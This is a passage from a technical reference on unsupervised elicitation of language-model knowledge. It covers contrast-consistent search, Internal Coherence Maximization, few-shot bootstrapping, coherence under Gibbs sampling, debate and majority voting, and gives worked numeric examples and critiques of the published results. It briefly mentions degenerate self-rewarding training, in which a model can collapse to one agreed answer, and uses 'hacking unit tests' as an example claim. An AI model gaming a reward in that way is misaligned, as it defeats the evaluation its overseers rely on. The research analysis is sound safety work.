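If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, training minimises the average of:

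loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by giving everything a probability of 0.5, so the second term pushes one of the two toward zero. The loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and 0.25 when both are 0.5.

Swapping "true" and "false" on every question leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't determine which side of the probe means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever side gave the higher accuracy on each test set, and this choice relies on a very small amount of external feedback.

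CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after an adjustment that made them say "yes" half the time, and a probe trained on gold labels averaged 83.7%. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

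However, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words. A probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, has zero loss. The proof shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to represent most of them, and the loss alone doesn't determine which property training will find.

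Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each one. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In another experiment, they added a randomly chosen opinion of the review to the prompt and attributed it to Alice, described as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion. They conclude that CCS finds whichever feature is most prominent in the activations. In a post about this work, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues were more than 95% confident that CCS would not directly help to align AI systems, but only 70% confident that the same was true of consistency-based methods in general.

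### Labels that predict one another

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) also uses consistency but adds a second requirement, that the model should be able to predict each label from all the others. For claims x₁ … x_N with labels y₁ … y_N, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* defines:

mutual predictability = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims)

To compute one term, the software puts the other claims and their labels in the prompt as in-context examples, then reads off the probability that the pretrained model gives to yᵢ. The sum is high when the labels follow a single pattern that the model recognises. (The coherence that Qiu and colleagues propose is closely related, but conditions each answer only on the earlier ones.)

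Giving every claim the same label is also a very predictable pattern, because after a hundred "True" labels the next one is almost certain to be "True". ICM therefore subtracts a penalty for contradictions:

score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Labels contradict each other if they mark two different answers to the same maths problem as right, or if they give "A is better than B" the same label as "B is better than A".

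The paper illustrates the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

(Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works.) The paper gives no probabilities, so suppose that the model gives each label in a set the probability shown here when it sees the other three:

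| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | Mutual predictability | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −1.43 | 0 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.40 | −3.67 | 0 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 |

The first set is correct and has the highest mutual predictability of the three without contradictions. The second reverses every label and is just as consistent. It scores lower only because the model associates "harmless" with honesty more than with lying. The CCS loss would be the same for both sets. ICM can distinguish them, but only as well as the model understands the words in the claims.

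The most predictable set is the one with four "True" labels. The published formula counts each contradictory pair in both orders, so this set loses four points. With α = 1, that would be more than enough to rule it out. But in the experiments α started at 50, which would give this set a score of −14.3, higher than the correct set's −21.1. The penalty can therefore be too weak on its own. The paper reports that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so the search also repairs them directly.

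### The search

Every extra claim doubles the number of possible label sets, so a search can't try them all. ICM adapts simulated annealing, a technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution early on to avoid getting stuck:

1. Label a few randomly chosen claims at random (usually eight), and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another claim, usually an unlabelled one that a consistency rule links to a labelled one. Sometimes choose one that already has a label, so that the search can correct earlier mistakes.
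3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable given the current labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent combination of labels for the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the new set of labels if the score has risen. If the score has changed by a negative amount Δ, keep the new set with probability e^(Δ/T).
6. Lower T and return to the second step.

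T starts at 10 and falls slowly, so a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. The finished labels then serve as in-context examples or as training data for the same model.

The search can recover from a bad start. On one test, accuracy fell only moderately when all of the initial labels were wrong. But starting with random labels for the entire dataset often left the search stuck. The consistency rules mattered more for some tasks than others. Without them, accuracy fell a little on questions about common misconceptions, but on the task of comparing two responses, the search almost always ended up giving every example the same label.

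### Accuracy close to gold labels

The paper tested ICM on pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether solutions to GSM8K problems were correct, whether answers in TruthfulQA (a test built around common misconceptions) were true, which of two responses in the Alpaca dataset was more helpful and harmless, and which of two blog posts a man had written. The table shows test accuracy for a CCS probe and for models that used labels from three sources:

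| Task | CCS | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels | The dataset's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | not tested | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on three tasks. On Alpaca, it did better than the dataset's own labels, but each of those labels was one person's opinion, while each test answer was the majority opinion of four people. On the gender task, people hired for the study were right only 60% of the time, so the model had an ability it could not have learned from human labels.

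ICM's mistakes also did less harm than random ones. The researchers randomly flipped correct labels until their accuracy matched ICM's, and models given these labels as in-context examples did worse than models given ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, fit the model's own understanding of the task. In reinforcement learning, errors that followed a pattern were more harmful than random ones, but in this test the labels only appeared in a prompt and did not change the model's weights.

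The method can't find a concept that the model doesn't already connect with the task. To show this, the researchers built pairs of poems in which the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model doesn't connect a poem's quality with whether it mentions the sun.

### A chat assistant trained without human preference labels

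The researchers then used ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The training examples were too long to fit together in one prompt, so the researchers fine-tuned the model on them instead. They split the data into parts, trained a copy of the model on all but one part, and used that copy to relabel the remaining part. They repeated this for every part, then resolved contradictions by keeping the label the model was most confident about.

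They labelled 5,000 pairs of responses this way and trained a reward model on them. They then used that reward model to train the assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. A second assistant was trained the same way, but with human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production. The two had similar average scores on prompts from the RewardBench test. The ICM assistant scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on maths and code.

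A production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus gave these scores, so the test measures how highly the assistants were rated by another model, presumably itself trained on human preferences. Tests of the two reward models against known answers were less favourable to ICM. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the model trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average. On the two hardest sets, that model reached 66%, while most of the other reward models were close to chance.

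An earlier version of the experiment went better. Wen, Ankner and colleagues reported in *Unsupervised Elicitation* that an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart. They also noted that people still have to describe the task, because the method gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

### What simpler methods achieve

ICM combines several ingredients, and Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested in January 2026 which of them matter. The simplest method they tried puts a few examples with random labels in the prompt. Another, few-shot bootstrapping, uses the model's predictions from one round as examples in the next:

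1. Have the model label some claims without any examples.
2. Put eight of these predictions in the prompt, half of them True and half False, and label new claims.
3. Put 32 or 128 of the new predictions in the prompt and label the rest.

They also tried making each round's labels consistent. When a problem had several solutions, for instance, they marked the answer the model was most confident in as true and the others as false. None of these methods directly maximises mutual predictability.

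They measured how much of the gap between no labels and gold labels each method closed. If accuracy is 50% with no labels and 70% with gold labels, a method that reaches 65% closes 75% of the gap. The ranges cover the different datasets:

| Source of labels | Gap closed, labels in the prompt | Gap closed, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

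The random labels in the first row contain no information about which answers are right, but the examples still show the model what kind of task it faces and how to write its answer. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within a point of gold-labelled examples. On GSM8K, random labels raised accuracy only to about 61%, compared with about 68% for gold labels, and closing much of that gap took two rounds of bootstrapping.

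It is therefore unclear how much mutual predictability contributes. A mentor on the follow-up work wrote in the comments on *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that the results had made them more sceptical that mutual predictability is important. Bootstrapping may still increase mutual predictability indirectly, because each new label depends on earlier ones.

ICM also takes far more compute. To decide whether to keep one new label, it has to run the model on every claim labelled so far, so the total number of runs grows with the square of the number of claims. Labelling 256 claims takes at least 33,000 runs, and labelling 2,560 takes more than three million. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four high-end GPUs to label 256 claims with Llama-3.1-70B, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 claims in about 40 minutes.

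They also had trouble reproducing ICM's results with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 claims. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. Stopping the search at the peak would require gold labels.

Two of the original results look weaker for other reasons. One is TruthfulQA, where, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, the consistency rule used the gold labels. It required answers to a question to share a predicted label whenever they shared a gold label. If London, Rome and Moscow are all wrong answers to a question, the rule forces them to be all true or all false, so a model that recognises one mistake also labels the other two correctly. This is external feedback, and it makes the 90.9% result hard to interpret.

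The original baseline on the gender task was probably too low. Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% with no labels, compared with the original 65%, and about 78% with gold labels. The gap between no labels and gold labels is therefore about 3 points, compared with about 15 originally. Differences in the prompts may explain part of this, since the original prompts ended with a stray space, which makes Llama predict a number instead of a word.

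All of these experiments used about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels improved by around 10 points, while the unsupervised methods mostly did not improve, or collapsed to 50–55% within two passes through the data. The collapse happened when the model kept relabelling the data during training, as in test-time reinforcement learning. Keeping the labels fixed prevented the collapse, but the extra data still did not help. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size. They suggest that a large gold-labelled set teaches a model something new, which unsupervised methods cannot do.

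### Moral judgements

Moral questions are a natural use for a method without gold labels, because people disagree about the answers. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) applied ICM to four pretrained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models labelled 2,024 everyday judgements from the Norm Bank collection, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. With every model, ICM's labels matched people's at least 81% of the time. Fine-tuning on these labels did about as well as fine-tuning on human ones.

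The benefit varied with the type of moral question. The table shows accuracy on the ETHICS benchmark before and after ICM:

| Model | Commonsense morality | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65% → 86% | 52% → 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 67% → 96% | 49% → 60% |

The commonsense questions describe something a person did and ask whether it was clearly wrong. The utilitarian questions ask which of two similar experiences is more pleasant, such as playing with a younger brother who giggles the whole time or playing with one who then naps without whining. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the difficulty of weighing consequences. The answers may also depend more on who labelled them.

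Another test measured social bias with 8,094 statements that combine 38 human rights with 213 groups of people. The pretrained models made errors on 11.97% of the statements, chat versions on 9.85% and ICM on 4.1%. This is weak evidence that ICM reduces bias. The test measures how consistently a model affirms that every group has every right, so "True" appears to be the correct label throughout. A method that tends to give everything the same label would do well on such a test without any knowledge of rights.

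In all of these tests, the gold labels are people's opinions, so agreement with them shows that a model knows what many people think, but not that those people are right. *Internal Coherence Maximization for Unsupervised Persona-Conditioned Value Specification in Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses ICM to produce separate labels for groups with different values. On the survey dataset OpinionQA, examples with ICM's labels gave 81.93% accuracy at predicting a group's answers, compared with 81.03% for gold labels. If ICM can find a coherent set of labels for each of several groups that disagree, coherence alone can't show which group is right.

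### Features more prominent than truth

The standard tests are unusually favourable to these methods because about half of the claims are true, every claim has a definite answer, and truth is usually the most obvious difference between claims. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets that lack these advantages. They tested CCS, several other probes and few-shot bootstrapping on Llama 3.1 models. They used bootstrapping in place of ICM because it gives labels of similar accuracy with much less compute.

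First they added distracting features to pairs of GSM8K solutions, one right and one wrong. When the prompt said that a professor supported one of the two answers, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when one solution had extra punctuation, and less than 2 when its verb tense was changed. The loss seems to depend on how prominent the feature is to the model.

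Political statements already contain such a feature, their political leaning. The LIAR dataset has statements from a fact-checking site, with separate labels for accuracy and leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched leaning better than accuracy, as they should. But almost every method's labels still matched leaning better when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct.

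In online comments, toxicity had a similar effect. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity at least as closely as they matched sexual explicitness.

ICM might do somewhat better than bootstrapping on these datasets, since it also searches for mutually predictable labels and repairs contradictions. But a set of labels that marks every left-wing statement as true could score very well even if the labels are false, because each label is easy to predict from the others and the set might not break any of ICM's consistency rules.

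### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

In many practical uses, the important cases are rare. For example, a system that looks for malicious code will see mostly safe code. Unbalanced data should be a particular problem for CCS because its third step subtracts averages. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so subtracting the averages removes the difference between true and false along with the effect of the last word.

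On GSM8K, CCS did get much worse when all the training solutions were correct. When they were all wrong, it did as well as with balanced data or better, although the argument applies equally to that case. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it.

The harder test used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded and ran a harmful program. Canavan and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75. A probe trained on gold labels for a much easier task, comparing sizes, scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

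Imbalance is only part of the problem here. In a summary of *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report that scores were low even with balanced data, partly because the methods picked up features such as text length.

The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give solutions very high or very low truth scores and political claims scores in the middle. Canavan and colleagues measured this with:

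relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / [½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

Var(G) and Var(P) are the variances of the scores for the GSM8K solutions and the political claims, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. If the averages are equal and the maths scores have ten times the variance of the political scores, relative confidence is 0.5/0.55, or 91%. If the two sets of scores have the same average and variance, it is 50%. If both variances are 1 but the averages are 4 apart, it is 0.5/5, or 10%, because the method is mainly separating maths from politics.

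No unsupervised method reached 60%, even though some ranked the maths solutions well. CCS mostly separated the two kinds of claim. Bootstrapping treated the political claims as ordinary questions of fact and marked all the liberal ones correct. Once its examples included liberal claims marked correct, each new liberal claim would have looked true as well. In this way, a preference can become a consistent set of labels without any evidence for it.

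### Two partial remedies

As one remedy, Canavan and colleagues trained a probe to minimise the CCS loss on unlabelled examples of the hard task and an ordinary supervised loss on gold-labelled examples of an easy task. The gold labels are meant to rule out features unrelated to truth. This method relies on external feedback, but nobody has to know the answers to the hard questions.

The other remedy is to combine many probes, in case at least some of them separate true statements from false ones. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256. In the unsupervised version, they added the probes one by one, counting a probe positively if it agreed with the existing group on more than half of the training examples and negatively otherwise, so that the probes would not cancel out. Another version, which combines the two remedies, gave more weight to probes that did better on the easy labelled task.

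These ensembles helped in some cases. On the political statements, only ensembles built from principal components, the directions in which the activations differ most, produced labels that followed factual accuracy more than political leaning. On the online comments, the same ensembles still produced labels that followed toxicity when the prompt asked about sexual content. Canavan and colleagues needed gold labels to tell the success from the failure, and the people who most need these methods would not have any.

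## Can these methods be written as one search for coherence?

Bootstrapping and Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) both label a question using the labels of other questions, and in a debate each argument depends on the opponent's. Qiu and colleagues propose that all three methods search for the set of answers with the highest joint probability under a pretrained model. They call the logarithm of a set's joint probability its coherence. In the first version of their paper, they described debate, simple bootstrapping and ICM as special cases of maximising coherence. In the revised version, they call only debate an exact instance and describe the other two as close relatives.

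### Contexts, assignments and the prior

A context is one question together with its competing possible answers, and an answer assignment chooses one answer for every context. The prior is a fixed model, usually the pretrained one, whose probabilities can take earlier answers into account. The earlier answers can go into the prompt as examples, or the model can train on them. If a₁ … aₙ are the chosen answers and P is the prior's probability, then:

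coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Coherence is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean a more probable assignment. Its negative is the number of bits needed to write the assignment in a code built from the prior.

Qiu and colleagues illustrate this with two questions about sauces, one for burgers and one for fries. They leave a small, unspecified probability for pairs that combine mayonnaise with something else. Setting it to 0.01 gives this table of joint probabilities:

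| | Burger: mayonnaise | Burger: mustard | Burger: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fries: mayonnaise | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Fries: ketchup | 0.01 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| Fries: other | 0.01 | 0.165 | 0.165 |

Mayonnaise is the least popular choice for each food on its own. Its column adds up to 0.32, while mustard and "other" have 0.34 each, and the rows for the fries have the same totals. But people who put mayonnaise on one food nearly always put it on the other. Mayonnaise on both therefore has a coherence of log₂ 0.30, or −1.74, compared with −2.60 for mustard and ketchup. Choosing the most probable sauce for each food separately would miss the most coherent pair.

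### Does the order of the questions matter?

The definition adds up the answers in a particular order. For coherence to be a single number, every order has to give the same total, which Qiu and colleagues guarantee by assuming the chain rule:

P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) = P(a₂) × P(a₁ | a₂)

The rule must also hold when the prior is conditioned on other answers. Probabilities from one joint table always satisfy it. For example, the probability of mayonnaise on the burger and ketchup on the fries is 0.32 × 0.03125 if we start with the burger, and 0.34 × 0.0294 if we start with the fries. Both products equal 0.01.

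A language model has no such table. It reads its examples in sequence, and rearranging them can change its predictions. The order of the data also matters in fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well the rule holds in either case, and treat the rule as a first approximation.

Researchers have tested a consequence of the rule. Suppose a model answers question 1 at random, according to its own probabilities, and then predicts the answer to question 2. Averaged over the possible answers to question 1, the prediction is:

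Σ P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) = P(a₂) × Σ P(a₁ | a₂) = P(a₂)

The sums run over every a₁, and the first step uses the chain rule. A model's predictions should therefore stay the same on average after it conditions on its own answers, which is the martingale property from the theory of debate. If the average changes, the model's predictions violate the chain rule.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) found such a drift on simple synthetic tasks, where the property held for short sequences but failed for longer ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, saw nearly the opposite on an ordinary test. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same CommonsenseQA question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Starting the list with five independently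 sampled answers removed most of the shift.

This is mildly encouraging for coherence, because the prompt nearly always contains many answers during a search over a large dataset. But Kim and colleagues repeated a single question, while coherence concerns answers to different questions. They also point out that a stable average does not prove the martingale property holds.

Coherence can still be useful when the rule fails. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) argues that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction but can be measured as a number of extra bits. In the sauce example, mayonnaise on both leads by 0.86 bits. If reordering the questions changed each total by at most 0.2 bits, the same pair would lead in any order, but if it could change a total by two bits, the leading pair might depend on the order.

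### Gibbs sampling over answers

Checking every assignment is impossible for all but the smallest datasets. A hundred questions with four options each have about 10⁶⁰ assignments. Qiu and colleagues therefore use Gibbs sampling, which Geman and Geman applied to restoring images in 1984:

1. Start with any answer assignment.
2. Choose a question at random.
3. Show the prior all the other questions with their current answers, leaving out the current answer to the chosen question.
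4. Raise the probability of each possible answer to the power β and rescale the results to sum to one.
5. Sample a new answer from these probabilities, and return to the second step.

Here β is one divided by the sampling temperature, not the weight of the KL penalty. If the search can get from any assignment to any other by changing one answer at a time, then in the long run the share of time it spends on an assignment is proportional to that assignment's joint probability raised to the power β.

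The proof compares two assignments that differ in one answer. By the chain rule, that question can go last in the sum, so all the other terms are the same and the two joint probabilities differ only by the factor for that answer. The search samples the answer using the same factor, so moves between the two assignments balance. With β = 1, the search moves from mayonnaise on both to mayonnaise and ketchup at a rate proportional to 0.30 × (0.01/0.32), and back at the same rate, proportional to 0.01 × (0.30/0.32).

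A larger β concentrates the search on the most coherent assignment, but it also makes it harder to get there from somewhere else:

| β | Share of time on mayonnaise for both | Chance of switching the fries to mayonnaise when the burger has mustard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1 in 34 |
| 2 | 45% | 1 in 550 |
| 5 | 83% | 1 in 2.4 million |
| 10 | 99% | 1 in 3 trillion |

To get from mustard and ketchup to mayonnaise on both, the search has to pass through a pair that hardly anyone chooses. With β = 10 the theorem still holds, but nobody could run the search long enough to see the result. Starting with a small β and raising it gradually would help, which is the idea behind ICM's simulated annealing.

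Resampling one answer at a time is also impractical when the prior is conditioned on earlier answers by training, because every step would need a new training run. Qiu and colleagues propose a version with fewer training runs. Each round keeps a random share γ of the answers, trains a fresh copy of the original prior on them, and resamples the rest at once. Answers resampled in the same round aren't conditioned on one another, so this comes close to true Gibbs sampling only when γ is near 1. Their experiments included a γ of 0.25, which resamples three-quarters of the answers together.

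### Debaters who reply at the same time

Qiu and colleagues represent debate with two contexts, "Why is P correct?" and "Why is P incorrect?", where P is some claim and each possible answer is an argument. A proponent and an opponent take turns replacing their arguments in response to each other, which is Gibbs sampling with two questions.

However, the two debaters in Qiu and colleagues' pseudocode reply simultaneously, each responding to what the other argued on the previous turn. Qiu and colleagues note that this order differs from ordinary Gibbs sampling and write that it doesn't affect the proof. This is wrong, because the proof covers only moves that change one answer at a time.

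When both debaters reply at the same time, the debate splits into two separate sequences of arguments. The proponent's argument on turn 2 responds to the opponent's on turn 1, which responded to the proponent's on turn 0. The opponent's argument on turn 2 belongs to the other sequence, which started with the opponent's argument on turn 0. Each debater's arguments, considered alone, still converge to the right frequencies. But the two arguments on any given turn come from different sequences, so in the long run they are independent, and the probability of a pair is the product of the two arguments' individual probabilities.

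In the sauce example with β = 1, the burger and fries would each have mayonnaise 32% of the time, regardless of the other:

| Pair | Taking turns | Replying at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on both | 30% | 10.2% |
| Mayonnaise on one food (four pairs) | 1% each | 10.9% each |
| No mayonnaise (four pairs) | 16.5% each | 11.6% each |

The most coherent pair becomes the rarest of the nine. Making each reply more decisive doesn't reliably fix this. Suppose every reply is the most probable one, starting with mayonnaise on the burger and ketchup on the fries. The burger changes to mustard to go with the ketchup, while the fries change to mayonnaise to go with the burger's mayonnaise. On the next turn they both change back, and this repeats forever.

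Having the proponent answer the opponent's latest argument fixes the error. The error may be a slip in the turn numbers, because the pseudocode also requires an opening argument from the opponent but never generates one, and the corrected version doesn't need it. With this change, the claim that debate is an exact instance holds for the described procedure.

That procedure still differs from the debates run in experiments. It produces a well-matched pair of arguments, one for P and one against, but their high coherence doesn't show which side is right. In debates between advocates, a judge decides that. Qiu and colleagues also cite the accuracy gains that Du, Li and colleagues reported, but in those experiments the copies all revise at once, and each is given its own previous answer. In true Gibbs sampling, they would revise one at a time, each without its own previous answer.

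### Bootstrapping and the value of β

In the simple bootstrapping that Qiu and colleagues analyse, the model answers the questions one after another, with all its earlier answers in the prompt, and never revises them. With β = 1, the probability of the whole list is the product of the conditional probabilities, so bootstrapping draws each assignment with its prior probability. It favours coherent assignments no more than the prior does, so mayonnaise on both comes up 30% of the time.

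For other values of β close to 1, they show that the gap between bootstrapping and ideal Gibbs sampling is at most proportional to |β − 1|. They measure the gap by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. This bound is only useful near β = 1, but a search for the most coherent assignment needs a large β.

The two methods give very different results in the sauce example. Bootstrapping picks the burger's sauce first. With β = 5, raising 0.32, 0.34 and 0.34 to the fifth power lowers the chance of mayonnaise from 32% to 27%. The fries then almost always match, so bootstrapping puts mayonnaise on both 27% of the time, compared with 83% for Gibbs sampling. With β = 10, the figures are 21% and 99%. Sharpening each choice separately makes bootstrapping less likely to find the best pair, because it picks the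 burger's sauce before taking the fries into account.

The proof also makes the strong assumption that the prior's prediction for a new question approaches a fixed distribution after enough earlier answers, whatever those answers were. A long list of examples with "true" and "false" swapped would then lead to nearly the same prediction as a correct list. Coherence can only distinguish assignments by how well their answers predict one another, so this assumption removes much of what makes coherence useful.

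In the repeated rounds of bootstrapping that Canavan and colleagues used, new labels replace old ones, so an early mistake doesn't have to stay in the prompt. This makes bootstrapping in practice closer to the version of Gibbs sampling that resamples many answers at once than to the single pass in the theorem.

### Predicting each answer from all the others

ICM is the closest to coherence in form. The difference is that its main score, mutual predictability, conditions each answer on all the others instead of only the earlier ones. In the sauce example, both scores pick mayonnaise for both foods. Now suppose mayonnaise on both has a probability of only 0.04, each mixed pair has 0.001 and each of the four remaining pairs has 0.239. Someone who puts mayonnaise on one food still puts it on the other 95% of the time:

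| Pair | Coherence | Mutual predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Mayonnaise on both | −4.64 | −0.14 |
| Mustard and ketchup | −2.06 | −2.01 |

Coherence now favours mustard and ketchup, but mutual predictability still favours mayonnaise by a wide margin. This is because coherence includes the low probability of choosing mayonnaise in the first place, while mutual predictability includes only the probability of each choice of mayonnaise given the other.

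The difference between coherence and mutual predictability matters for sets of beliefs that support one another but are false, such as conspiracy theories. Qiu and colleagues argue that such beliefs contradict the pretraining data, so the prior gives them low coherence. This defence is weaker for mutual predictability, because a set of unlikely beliefs can score very well if each belief makes the others likely. Qiu and colleagues relate the difference to a debate in philosophy about reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and particular judgements fit together. Some philosophers worry that letting beliefs support one another in both directions is circular.

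Qiu and colleagues argue that mutual predictability and coherence nearly agree on large datasets. Once the prompt contains many answers, adding more barely changes the next prediction, so most of the terms are almost the same in both sums. But the few early terms that differ can still determine which labelling scores higher. Suppose two ways of labelling a thousand claims are equally easy to predict once the pattern is clear, but the prior gives one pattern a probability of 99% and the other 1%. Mutual predictability scores them equally, while coherence favours the more plausible pattern by about 6.6 bits.

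ICM also has rules against contradictions, which are not part of coherence. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that removing these rules often left the best achievable accuracy unchanged but made the results vary more, so it treats mutual predictability as more important. According to Qiu and colleagues, ICM works only with a few fixed options because it needs more computation than Gibbs sampling, which can also handle free-form text.

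### Majority voting and self-refinement

Qiu and colleagues do not reduce majority voting or self-refinement to coherence, so the analysis of these two methods is this reference's own.

Voting looks like the simplest possible case, with only one context. The coherence of an answer is then just the logarithm of its probability, and a vote over enough samples finds the answer with the highest one. But this works only if the possible answers are final answers, with the reasoning summed out. Suppose a model that multiplies 17 by 24 has four ways of reaching 408, each with probability 0.08, and one way of reaching 398, with probability 0.12:

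| What counts as an answer | Coherence for 408 | Coherence for 398 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole response | −3.64 for each way | −3.06 |
| The final number only | −1.64 | −3.06 |

If each context's answer is a whole response, the most coherent one is the response that ends in 398, and a larger β favours it more. With β = 5, it is 1.9 times as likely as the other four responses combined. If the probabilities of responses with the same final answer are added up first, 408 is about 135 times as likely as 398. Maximising coherence over whole responses can therefore give a different answer from voting.

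The one-context version also doesn't measure how coherent an answer is with the answers to other questions. Voting on many questions finds the most probable answer to each one separately, which is why it missed mayonnaise in the sauce example. At worst, the votes contradict each other, like the two unanimous "yes" answers about 9.11 and 9.9. Voting therefore maximises coherence across a dataset only in special cases, such as when the answers are independent under the prior.

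Self-refinement is harder to write as a search for coherence because Self-Refine rewrites an answer with the old draft in the prompt, while Gibbs sampling leaves the old answer out when replacing it. This difference changes the outcome. By the keep-and-fix identity, accuracy under self-refinement settles at the same value wherever it starts, so the result depends on how the model revises rather than on how probable each answer was under the prior.

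Revision could sample from a prior that gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 only if it turned right answers into wrong ones as often as it turned wrong answers into right ones. A model that keeps 95% of its right answers would have to fix exactly 7.5% of its wrong ones, because 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.4 × 0.075. Its accuracy would then stay at 60%, so self-refinement would not improve the model.

One could treat the draft and the criticism as two contexts and resample each given the other. This would be Gibbs sampling if the model rewrote the draft from the criticism alone, but in Self-Refine the prompt for the rewrite also contains every earlier draft.

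### A fixed prior or a changing model

Training on majority votes or confidence differs from optimizing coherence in a more basic way. These rewards depend on the model being trained, so each update changes both the answers and the standard used to judge them. A model that answers 7 to every question always agrees with itself, so it gets the same maximum voting reward as a model that answers every question correctly.

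Coherence scores a set of answers by their log probability under a fixed model. Suppose the pretrained model gives the right answer to each of 100 questions a probability of 0.5 and the answer 7 a probability of 0.01, regardless of its answers to the other questions. The correct answers then have a coherence of −100 bits, while answering 7 to every question has a coherence of −664 bits.

Whether a method uses a fixed prior or the current model separates the methods more clearly than the reductions do. ICM, Gibbs sampling and bootstrapping with a fixed model all use a fixed prior. TTRL and methods that reduce the entropy of a model's answers use the current model, as do some newer versions. For example, TTRL-Guard, which Gkountouras and colleagues compared with their own method, monitors how stable each vote is during training and lowers the reward where the majority looks unreliable, but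 the votes still come from the changing model. Qiu and colleagues make a similar distinction. Their training procedure restarts from the prior in every round, and they write that continuing from the previous round's model usually leads to collapse.

A KL penalty can bring part of the fixed prior back into training on votes. If a model always gives one answer, its KL divergence from the pretrained model is minus the logarithm of that answer's original probability. In the example, this is 1 bit per question for the right answers and 6.6 bits for the answer 7, so a strong enough penalty would favour the right answers. However, the penalty is calculated separately for each question, so it can't penalise answers for being inconsistent with each other. The penalties in the collapse experiments were also much too weak to keep the model close to the pretrained one.

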